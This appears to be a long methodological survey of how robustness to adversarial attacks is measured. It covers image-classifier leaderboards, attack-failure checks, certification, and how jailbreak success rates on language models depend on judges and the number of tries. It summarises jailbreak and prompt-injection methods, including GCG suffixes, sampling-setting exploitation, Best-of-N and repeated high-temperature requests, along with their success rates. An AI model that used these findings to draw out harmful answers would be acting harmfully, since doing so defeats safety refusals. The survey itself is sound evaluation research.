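| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson, 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| 2 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 (Amini, 2024) | 93.60% | 73.10% | 21.9% |
| 8 | Mixture of two networks (Bai, 2023) | 95.23% | 68.06% | 28.5% |
| 12 | WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal, 2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% | 25.5% |
| 35 | WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon, 2019) | 89.69% | 59.53% | 33.6% |
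| 76 | WideResNet-28-10, no defence | 94.78% | 0.00% | 100% |

The last two rows strongly support this view. The two models have the same architecture and face the same attack, but one keeps about two thirds of its right answers and the other keeps none. Small differences are harder to interpret. The top two models are only 0.61 points apart, so their order is certain only if AutoAttack overestimates the robust accuracy of each by less than that. The order also depends on which rate the ranking uses, because clean accuracies differ. The model in twelfth place by robust accuracy would be sixth by fooling rate.

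RobustBench generally accepts only models that have non-zero gradients, contain no randomness and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues say that defences which break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The rules therefore exclude many models on which AutoAttack would fall far short of the strongest possible attack, so RobustBench doesn't rely on AutoAttack being strong against every model.

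Fixing the attack can also conflict with using the strongest one for each model. RobustBench accepts results from outside attacks adapted to a particular defence, partly because new defences could become overadapted to AutoAttack. The goal is to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model, as the closest available estimate of its worst case, so two entries may come from different attacks.

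### System cards

Developers of large language models make similar comparisons in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. They run a set of attacks on the new model and on earlier or rival models, and report the success rates side by side. One common attack is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document the model will read. The comparison depends on how the developers judge success and how many attempts the attacker gets.

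Press coverage of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, gave attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The reported 63.0% suggests that some of the tested situations were much easier to attack than others, which the single-attempt rate doesn't show.

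RobustBench warns about overadaptation, which is a concern here too. If a developer trains a new model on attacks like those in the test, the same test may be weaker against the new model than it was against the old one. The success rate would then fall by more than the worst-case risk does.

### Checking whether an attack is strong enough

Nobody knows the true worst-case accuracy of most models, so researchers usually can't calculate an attack's shortfall directly. They can instead compare the attack with others, look for signs that it malfunctioned, or try it on a model they know is vulnerable.

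The optimality score, which compares an attack with the best results of many attacks on the same model, comes from Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*. Let ρ be the model's clean accuracy, and let ε₀ be the smallest perturbation limit at which the best results bring accuracy down to zero. Plot accuracy against the perturbation limit, and let A be the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀ and A* the area under the best curve. The score on this model is

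(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

For example, if ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10, then ρε₀ is 9. If the best area is 3, an attack with an area of 3.6 scores (9 − 3.6)/(9 − 3), or 90%.

Cinà and colleagues stopped each attack after a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model. When the perturbation limit applied to the largest change in any pixel, a version of APGD that tries several target labels scored 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. The fast gradient sign method scored only 62.9% on CIFAR-10 because it needed larger perturbations than the best attacks did. With no limit on perturbation size, it fooled the models on 97.6% of images.

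No attack reached 100%, and even the attacks' combined curve is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A high average score over a few models doesn't guarantee a small shortfall on a new model with an unusual defence.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for signs that an attack has malfunctioned. Most white-box attacks use the gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would raise or lower the loss, the quantity that the attack tries to improve. Pintor and colleagues describe six warning signs:

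- The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it.
- The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the input, so the gradient is a poor guide.
- The attack finds an adversarial example on the way but returns a later input that the model classifies correctly.
- The attack is still improving when it stops. The test is whether its best loss so far moved by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps.
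- The altered input fools a surrogate but not the victim.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the alteration, when success is always possible because the attacker could substitute a picture of something else.

They found the third fault in the projected gradient descent code of the four most widely used attack libraries. They then used the signs to repair the evaluations of seven defences, with 100 test inputs for each. The table gives the robust accuracies.

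| Defence | Original attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
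| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The columns for the two APGD attacks show why fixing the attack isn't enough. APGD-DLR reduced the accuracy of defensive distillation to 0%, leaving no shortfall. On the detector in the fifth row, it left an accuracy of 68% when another attack could reach 1%, a shortfall of at least 67 points. APGD-CE succeeded on the detector but failed on distillation. Running both and keeping the lower accuracy for each model removes most of these errors, but not those for JPEG compression or k-winners-take-all. JPEG compression blocks gradients, and k-winners-take-all makes the loss very noisy. RobustBench's entry rules exclude models that block gradients, but not models that only have a noisy loss.

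None of the signs appeared when Pintor and colleagues attacked an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, whose robust accuracies were 0% and 48%. But five models from RobustBench showed the last sign. On each model, attacks with no limit on the alteration failed on two to five of the ten inputs tried. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable, although they ran only the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack. One of the five models, trained with a method called MMA, had accuracies of 47% and 49% under the two attacks. Its leaderboard score is 41.44%, which suggests that the rest of AutoAttack finds additional failures, though sampling error could also explain part of the gap. Pintor and colleagues warn that an evaluation with none of the signs may still overestimate robustness.

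The binarization test uses a model that is vulnerable by design. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) builds a modified classifier for each test image, keeping every layer of the defended network except the last. It samples altered versions of the image, some well within the permitted limit and some exactly at it, and trains a new last layer to give the two groups different labels. The unaltered image goes in the first group, so every version in the second group is an adversarial example.

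They run the original attack on these modified classifiers and record how often it finds an adversarial example. The worst-case accuracy of the modified classifiers is zero, so any accuracy that remains under the attack means the attack missed adversarial examples that exist. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. It should also do much better than random guessing with about the same number of queries, because otherwise the test is too easy.

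The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed. In one of them, the attack found the planted adversarial examples only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues traced the failure to a mistake in the evaluation code, which let part of the network change its behaviour during the attack. They fixed the mistake and increased the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found the planted examples every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less. Another defence tries to detect adversarial inputs, but the original attack was not designed to evade the detector. A new attack that was designed to do so reduced the robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

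Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to change the label that the model predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The modified classifiers make no mistakes on unaltered images, so the test couldn't expose this error. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, which made the test too easy. Zimmermann and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for a good evaluation.

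They also note that an attack's strength depends on the defence it faces. In their tests of one 2019 defence, for example, ordinary projected gradient descent reduced robust accuracy to 32.32%, APGD to 8.16%, and FAB to 0.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* dropped FAB from AutoAttack because FAB posed no threat to the models tested. The paper's accuracies, measured on a quarter of the test images, were only about 0.5% higher than those on the leaderboard. Dropping FAB may be safe for those models, but on the 2019 defence it would have hidden most of the failures that remained after APGD.

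### Measures that need no single attack

Some measures let researchers avoid choosing a single perturbation limit or a single attack. Su and colleagues used the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. With these values, researchers can calculate the fooling rate at any limit by counting the images that need a perturbation no larger than that limit. The median value is the limit at which half the attacks succeed. But the values still come from an attack, and a better attack might find smaller perturbations, so a model can look more robust than it is.

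Certification works from the other direction. Instead of searching for a harmful alteration, it proves that none exists within a certain distance of an input, called the certified radius. The share of inputs that the model labels correctly and certifiably at a given limit is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy:

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

If both outer figures are available, the attack's shortfall can't be larger than the difference between them.

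The main drawback of certification is that it often works only for models built with it in mind, and these may be much less accurate. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 in several ways. Its clean accuracy was 84.22% with ordinary adversarial training, but 35.94% with CROWN-IBP, a method that calculates limits on the network's possible outputs. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, reached 74.41%, but its certificates are probabilistic and use a different measure of distance. A low certified accuracy also doesn't prove that a model is weak, because the proof method may fail to certify predictions that are actually robust.

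CLEVER estimates, without running an attack, the smallest perturbation that could fool a model. It divides the gap between the scores of the correct label and a wrong one by an estimate of how quickly that gap can shrink near the image. To get that estimate, it samples gradients around the image and uses extreme value theory to extrapolate to the steepest one. Su and colleagues computed CLEVER scores for 100 images and found, as with their attacks, that more accurate networks were generally less robust. The score is meant to be a lower bound, but this isn't guaranteed, because it will be too high if the samples miss a steep region.

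ROBY, another measure that runs no attack, was validated by its correlation with attack success rate. Like the Fisher information score of Zhang, Li and colleagues, it therefore depends on attack results for its support and inherits some of the uncertainty about the attacks. If an attack has a large shortfall on some models, a measure that agrees with its success rates will overestimate the robustness of those models too.

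### The easiest inputs to attack

Even a perfect attack would give only an average over the test images. A robust accuracy of 90% doesn't show which inputs fail, or how small an alteration can fool the model. Jung and Szyller look for the weakest points by planting canaries, which are training images with deliberately wrong labels.

They choose images that seem close to a decision boundary and replace each correct label with the wrong label that a reference model rates as most probable. After training a new model on these labels, they check which false labels it has learned. They then run a targeted attack on those images to see whether a small alteration makes the model predict the correct label.

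The table shows the results for three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with 1% canaries and a pixel limit of 8/255. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Training method | Ordinary attack success rate | Canaries whose false label the model learned | Learned canaries that the attack reversed | Canaries both learned and reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% | 61.4% |
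| MART | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% | 63.0% |

The attack reversed 91.10% of the learned canaries for the Madry model, compared with an ordinary success rate of 36.82%. Even at a limit of 4/255, it reversed 61.13% of them. The ordinary rate therefore gives little idea of how fragile the model's predictions are on these images.

The two rates aren't directly comparable, however. The ordinary attack makes the model misclassify images it had classified correctly, while the canary attack makes it correctly classify images it had learned to mislabel. Jung and Szyller chose the canary images because they seemed easy to push across a decision boundary. The false labels may also be easier to undo because most similar images in the training data have correct labels.

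The canaries are also weak evidence for ranking the three methods. TRADES looks best when only the learned canaries are counted, but it learned nearly all of the false labels, while the Madry model learned about two thirds. Each model's rate therefore comes from a different set of images. Over all the canaries, the Madry model has the lowest rate and MART the highest.

The certified defences allow a comparison that doesn't depend on how well an attack works. With randomized smoothing and 1% canaries, no attack succeeded within a certified radius, but the average certified radius was much smaller for canaries (0.061) than for ordinary images (0.449), which the average for ordinary images alone doesn't show.

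## The view that the rates describe an attack and a model together

A comparison of models under a fixed attack assumes that success is defined the same way for each model and measured correctly. This is fairly easy to check for image classifiers, because every test image has a known label. It is harder for language models. The attack is usually a jailbreak, an attempt to make the model comply with a request it should refuse, such as a request for help with a phishing website, and someone has to decide whether each response counts as compliance.

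Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of jailbreak success rates often do not support the conclusions people draw from them. The argument applies equally to conclusions about attacks ("this method is more effective") and about models ("this system is safer").

### What a success rate estimates

Their starting point is a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years and 40% of patients on the old one do, nobody cares about those particular patients alone. The percentages matter as estimates of what would happen in a wider population. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate in the same way, as an estimate of an underlying quantity that they call the attack success probability, α. Three things define it:

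- The success criteria, a rule s that settles whether a response to a given request really is harmful.
- The goal distribution, which is the population of harmful requests that the test is meant to represent.
- The conditions, such as the attacker's access and resources.

In an experiment, a judge J stands in for s, and a finite list of requests stands in for the goal distribution. The judge may be a person, a search for refusal phrases or another language model. The experimenters also need a rule for combining several attempts at the same request into one result. The attack success rate usually counts the requests on which the attacker succeeded, rather than the individual attempts, and each request may have taken hundreds of attempts.

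The definition of α includes both the attack method and the target system, so a comparison is about one of them only if the other stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful.

Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. Measurement validity means that the reported rates accurately estimate the underlying probabilities. Confidence intervals don't establish either condition because they account only for sampling error.

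A precise definition isn't enough for a meaningful comparison either. Researchers could define a harmful response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and count such responses perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

The choice of requests can distort a comparison before any attack takes place. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large published evaluation of jailbreaks. Even without an attack, success rates on these requests ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 across the models in that evaluation. One reason is that many of the requests are harmless, such as a question about how creators of adult content manage their online presence. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, answering seven arguably would, and answering two would not. A high rate on such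 a list may just mean that the model answers reasonable questions.

### Counting attempts

Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, a method that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. For each request, the developers collected 8 responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was a success. The developers compared this with GCG, an attack that adds a string of characters, optimised over 500 steps, to the request. For GCG, they collected one response per request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, a language model from Meta, the success rates were 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG.

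The first number is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 responses is a success, and the second is the chance that a single response is. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If a method works once in a hundred tries, the chance that at least one of 392 tries works is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. The method would therefore score 98% when any success in 392 tries counts, and 1% when it gets only one try. Generation Exploitation may well be the better attack, but comparing the two numbers doesn't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which GCG also gets 392 tries, using strings it produced along the way, and succeeds if any of them works.

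The table shows how far the choice of count can move a rate when nothing about the attack or the model changes.

| Chance of success per try | At least one success in 10 tries | Success in all 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | practically 0% |
| 20% | 89.3% | practically 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | practically 100% | 34.9% |

Real requests differ in difficulty, which makes it harder to convert a success rate at one number of tries into a rate at another. Suppose that on one model every request has a 1% chance of succeeding per try, and on another model one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. Both models have a single-try rate of 1%, but over 392 tries the first model's rate climbs to 98% while the second's stays at 1%. The slow rise in attack success rates on Claude Opus 4.5 is consistent with requests differing in difficulty.

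Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect when they reran the Generation Exploitation experiment with 49 responses per request under each setting. They also added two higher temperatures, which make a model's word choices more random. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the single-try success rate stayed around 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the rate of at least one success in 49 tries kept rising with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but more of them went from practically no chance of success to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries. The settings that had seemed to make the model more vulnerable mostly made repeated tries more effective.

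If repetition accounts for so much of an attack's success, an elaborate attack should have to beat plain repetition. The evaluation with the 160 requests compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 attempts per request, but its baseline was a single response to the unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at temperature 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 methods had a reported rate of 88% on this model, and most were below 60%.

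The 83% does not estimate how often the model gives dangerous help, because the judge differed from the one in the original evaluation and the list was the same one that contains so many harmless requests. The temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high, and an attacker using an ordinary chat page may be unable to set it. But the result does show that a single response is too weak a baseline for a method that gets 50 tries.

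Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent each of 50 plain requests from AdvBench, a common test set, to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times. They used temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models. In their main experiment, with one response per request, all three of their judges had given the unaltered requests a success rate of zero on this model. After 100 responses, the rate was 100% by a check for refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by a language model, Qwen3-30B, that followed a published scoring guide. One of the researchers read the responses and informally estimated the rate at about 42%. Repetition therefore extracts harmful answers at an ordinary temperature, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge.

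The number of responses allowed per request can also change which of two attacks has the higher success rate. On another model, Vicuna-7B, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses each, while one that places the request in a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% with a single response. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues then allowed both attacks at most five responses per request. The rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16%, and the fictional attack's rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

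### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose that the counts do match. The rates can still mislead if the judge makes mistakes. Let the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of truly successful responses that the judge marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) the share of unsuccessful ones that it wrongly marks as successes. Take the simplest case, with one response per request. A share α of the responses truly succeed, and the judge marks TPR × α of all responses correctly as successes. The remaining share, 1 − α, don't succeed, but the judge marks FPR × (1 − α) as successes anyway. Adding the two gives

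expected success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the formula with two equally vulnerable systems. The attack truly succeeds half the time on each, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's responses. The two error rates in the table follow from these figures and the expected success rates.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability | 50% | 50% |
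| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Expected success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks 14 points more vulnerable only because the judge more readily labels its responses harmful. The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both systems, so reporting it would not reveal the problem.

If the judge had the same error rates on both systems, the difference between the expected rates would be

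(TPR − FPR) × (difference between the true probabilities).

If error rates were the same for every system and attack, any judge better than chance would rank the systems correctly, though it would understate the gap between them. The ranking can be wrong when error rates vary with the system or the attack, and there is evidence that they do. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which judges often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made on other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT-based judge reversed the order, giving 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

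Repeated attempts make the effect of false positives much worse. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses and its mistakes are independent, it will mark at least one of 100 harmless responses 63% of the time. With 392 responses, the measured attack success rate could be 98% even for a model that never gave any harmful help. This is a reason to doubt the higher figures for repeated plain requests, and Nguyen, Menon and colleagues found incoherent text among the responses.

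Their main experiment compared eight attacks on three models. An attack that works through translation ranked first under the refusal-phrase check, at 96.0%, and last under the Qwen3 judge, at 2.7%. When they read the 50 final responses from Vicuna that a separate scoring model had selected, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

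The order of the models was steadier than the order of the attacks. The table averages their results over the eight attacks.

| Model | Refusal-phrase check | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 86.8% | 27.5% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
| Llama 2-7B | 44.8% | 14.8% | 10.0% |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, even though their rates for Llama 2 range from 10.0% to 44.8%. This agreement is weak support for using the rates to rank models, because there are only three models, they differ a lot in how readily they refuse, and the classifier's rates for the lower two are just 3 points apart.

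### Checking the judges against people

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested how well automated judges assess the responses that attacks produce. Developers usually validate a judge on a fixed set of responses, where it tends to agree with people. Schwinn and colleagues suspected that this agreement breaks down when the responses come from different models or from attacks that distort the text, or when they concern topics on which harm is hard to recognise.

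The researchers drew 100 requests at random from the HarmBench benchmark and ran five attacks on four open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 of the responses themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. They checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

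The comparison of four automated judges with these ratings used a sample in which half the responses were harmful for each pair of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Changing a judge's threshold for harm didn't help much. One test of this is how often a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one. JailJudge did so between 48% and 64% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem either, because they often made the same mistakes.

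These results look worse than they would on a typical set of responses. To save effort, Schwinn and colleagues had people rate only responses that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge should get right, so the near-chance accuracy is the judges' accuracy on hard cases. But hard cases decide the success rate when an attack produces thousands of responses and counts as successful if just one passes.

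StrongREJECT was wrong about most of the 6,642 responses it had marked as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them, about 22%, as harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside this count, but it seems to have swapped the two percentages, since it also reports that higher ratings were rarer.)

The judge's mistakes affected some attacks more than others. Schwinn and colleagues corrected each success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirmed. In one of their comparisons, Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request, had the highest rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Much of its apparent strength came from the many chances the judge had to count a failed attempt as a success.

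This correction removes false positives but doesn't restore the successes the judge missed. In the single-response case, multiplying the rate by the precision gives exactly TPR × α. For the two equally vulnerable systems in the earlier table, the corrected rates would be 38% and 45%, so the systems would still look different. Restoring the missed successes requires an estimate of the TPR, which would require human ratings of some responses the judge passed as safe, and the study has no such ratings.

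### Asking the same judge again

Many automated judges also have a temperature setting, and at temperatures above zero a judge may give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured this effect in *The Great Pretender* by running four attacks on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark and two versions of the judge Llama Guard, and counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave a harmful verdict k times in a row rather than once.

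Using ten verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For the PAIR attack, it fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

They then changed the judge's temperature. At zero, requiring ten verdicts gave the same rate as requiring one, because the judge always repeated its verdict. At 1.0, the ten-verdict rates were 15 to 54 points lower than at zero. The largest drop was for an attack called Crescendo, from 86% to 32%. Elsewhere the paper describes the 54 points as inflation of the single-verdict rate, but they are a drop in the ten-verdict rate.

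Monteuuis and colleagues present the study as a test of whether jailbreaks work consistently. The result at temperature zero suggests that it mainly tests whether the judge is consistent, since the decline disappears when the judge's randomness is removed. A judge at temperature zero can still be wrong, though, and may make the same mistake ten times. Some of the numbers are also rough, because at least one part of the evaluation used only ten requests, so one changed verdict there moves a rate by 10 percentage points.

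The strictness of the search also had a large effect. When the search accepted a prompt only after it passed ten checks in a row, the later ten-verdict rate was 12 to 30 points higher than when one check was enough. Two papers could therefore report quite different rates for attacks they both call Best-of-N.

### Whether performance under attack escapes the objection

For language models, the objection applies to performance under attack as well as to success rates, so it doesn't support listing the two separately, as the object-detection survey does. The natural measure of performance under attack is the share of responses that are safe, which is one minus the success rate when both use the same judge and count. The two equally vulnerable systems in the example would score 54% and 40% on this measure, and the 14-point gap would be just as false as the gap in their success rates.

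Scores for ordinary tasks have the same weakness when a language model grades the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) derives the same formula for accuracy, with the true share of correct answers in place of α. An unreliable judge can distort a model's measured performance with and without an attack, and the difference between the two.

This part of the objection mostly does not apply to image classifiers, because checking a predicted label against the known one leaves little room for error unless the image is mislabeled. Object detectors are in between. The evaluator has to choose overlap and confidence thresholds, but the software then applies them identically to every model.

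The objection about counting applies to image classifiers. AutoAttack combines four attacks and only one has to succeed, so adding a fifth can lower robust accuracy but never raise it. This is harmless when every model faces the same attacks. Extra attempts also have a clear purpose when a classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, because a harmful alteration within the limit either exists or doesn't, and more attempts only help to find it.

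A worst-case comparison of language models that sample their words needs a threat model that limits the number of tries. If a request has any chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of getting at least one approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. With unlimited tries, a model that fails once in a million responses would have the same worst case as one that fails every second time. The ranking of the models may also depend on the limit chosen.

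### How much standardisation can repair

A defender of the fixed-attack view can accept nearly all of this and reply that it describes careless experiments. Researchers could give every model the same requests and the same number of tries, combine the tries by the same rule, and have the same judge assess all the responses. That would address the comparison of 392 responses with one and the weak baseline for the 17 jailbreak methods.

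Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defends a version of this view. Kaur accepts that a harm rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as the model. But an evaluation can still support a claim that specifies these conditions. For example, if 520 independent prompts produce no harmful response, the harm rate under that procedure is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. This result does not bound the harm rate for a different attack or a different population of requests.

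Kaur also shows why holding a strong attack fixed is not always enough, since the test's value depends on how differently the attack behaves on safe and unsafe models. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure raises the odds that a model is safe by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). If another attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, its failure raises those odds by a factor of only 1.5 (0.15/0.10). The first attack is a much better test even though both are equally strong against unsafe models.

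Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran a standardised test in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They gave eight open-weight systems 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then altered by known jailbreaks, and judged both sets of responses by the same safety standard with the same automated judges. On average, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with the jailbreaks.

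Using the plain requests as a baseline cancels some judge error, but only if the judges are equally reliable on both kinds of response. Suppose a system never gives an unsafe response, and the judges wrongly flag 2% of its responses to plain requests and 10% of its responses to altered ones. The unsafe share would then appear to rise by 8 percentage points. Maple and colleagues report that their judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe and that the error rate was above their target. Three of the eight systems had fewer responses marked unsafe under attack than without one. This could be robustness, but the researchers also suggest that the judges may have erred, or that the systems may have failed to understand the altered requests or refused them because they looked like jailbreaks.

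Chouldechova and colleagues anticipated this reply and answered that standardising the set-up "is not enough", because a shared judge can still have different error rates on different systems. Many existing standards also have a practical gap, because using the same requests and judges doesn't equalise the attackers' budgets (*Fair ASR*, 2026).

Their own recommendation is to measure the judge's errors separately for each system and attack, and to correct for them where they differ. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate a judge's error rates from a sample of responses that people have also rated. Rearranging the formula for judge error then gives

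α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the two equally vulnerable systems, the correction gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5. If the error rates are known, it recovers the true value exactly.

The correction's accuracy depends on the denominator, TPR − FPR. If it is 0.6, an error of 1 point in the reported rate becomes an error of 1.7 points in α. If it is 0.1, as for a judge with 55% accuracy on a balanced sample, the same error becomes 10 points. Errors in the judge's estimated error rates grow in the same way. The correction can't make up for a judge that is close to guessing, so researchers then have to rely on human ratings or choose requests on which harm is easier to recognise. Schwinn and colleagues tried the latter and found 41 of their 100 requests on which the judges' average accuracy was 70%, though these easier requests may not represent the harms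 that matter most.

I think standardisation answers most of the objection for image classifiers, where success is judged against a known label. For language models, it answers the objection about counting, but the objection about judges remains open until someone measures the judges' errors on the systems and attacks in question. Maple and colleagues apply a similar standard to their own benchmark. They publish each system's overall result but withhold its results by type of harm until they can report margins of error that include the judges' mistakes.

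## Whether model rankings survive a change of attack

Even with a perfect judge and the same number of tries for every model, a lower attack success rate only shows that a model resisted the tested attack better. It might do worse than its rivals under a different attack. The views first differ on this point. If the rates measure model robustness, different attacks should rank the models in roughly the same order.

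To check whether model rankings survive a change of attack, researchers need to run several attacks on several models. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues describe such a contest in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). The organisers ran each attack on a secret set of 5,000 images and gave the altered images to every defence. They ranked the attacks by how often each one fooled the defences, and the defences by how many images each one classified correctly, so both rankings came from the same results.

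### Attack effects, model effects and interaction

Each number in such a table can be written as a sum of four parts:

success rate = overall average + attack effect + model effect + interaction.

The attack effect is an attack's average over all models minus the overall average. The model effect is a model's average over all attacks minus the overall average. The interaction is what remains of the result for a given attack and model after subtracting the overall average and both effects. Here is an invented example.

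| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 20% | 40% |
| Attack 2 | 50% | 70% |
| Attack 3 | 70% | 50% |

With only attacks 1 and 2, the interaction is zero. Model Y is 20 points more vulnerable under both attacks, and attack 2 is 30 points stronger on both models, so both the models and the attacks can be ranked. With only attacks 1 and 3, both models average 45% and the interaction is 10 points in every cell. Model X is more robust under attack 1 and model Y is more robust under attack 3, so neither is more robust in general.

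An interaction doesn't always reverse a ranking. If attack 2 had succeeded 50% of the time on model X and 90% on model Y, the gap between the models would have grown, but their order would have stayed the same.

The averages also depend on which attacks and models are in the table. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), the plan for a later contest, scored attacks only against the five best models, so success against weaker models did not count toward an attack's score.

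### Seven detectors and seven surrogates

Nguyen and colleagues published a table of this kind for object detectors. They used the EBAD attack to alter 500 COCO photographs, with each of seven detectors in turn as the surrogate, then tested all seven detectors on each set. Each detector was therefore tested against six transfer attacks and one white-box attack, in which it was its own surrogate.

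The table below shows each drop in mAP as a percentage of the clean score. The last column is calculated from the published results and excludes the white-box attacks.

| Detector | White-box fall | Average transfer fall | Range of transfer falls | Average fall it caused as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 27.4% | 11.1% | 7.1–19.1% | 6.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 17.4% | 10.0% | 7.8–14.0% | 8.0% |
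| DeTR | 8.0% | 7.9% | 7.2–8.8% | 6.4% |
| FCOS | 18.3% | 6.6% | 5.9–7.7% | 7.1% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet version | 22.8% | 5.1% | 3.8–6.2% | 7.9% |
| GLIP | 14.9% | 4.6% | 3.0–5.3% | 6.6% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet version | 43.4% | 4.4% | 3.0–7.6% | 6.8% |

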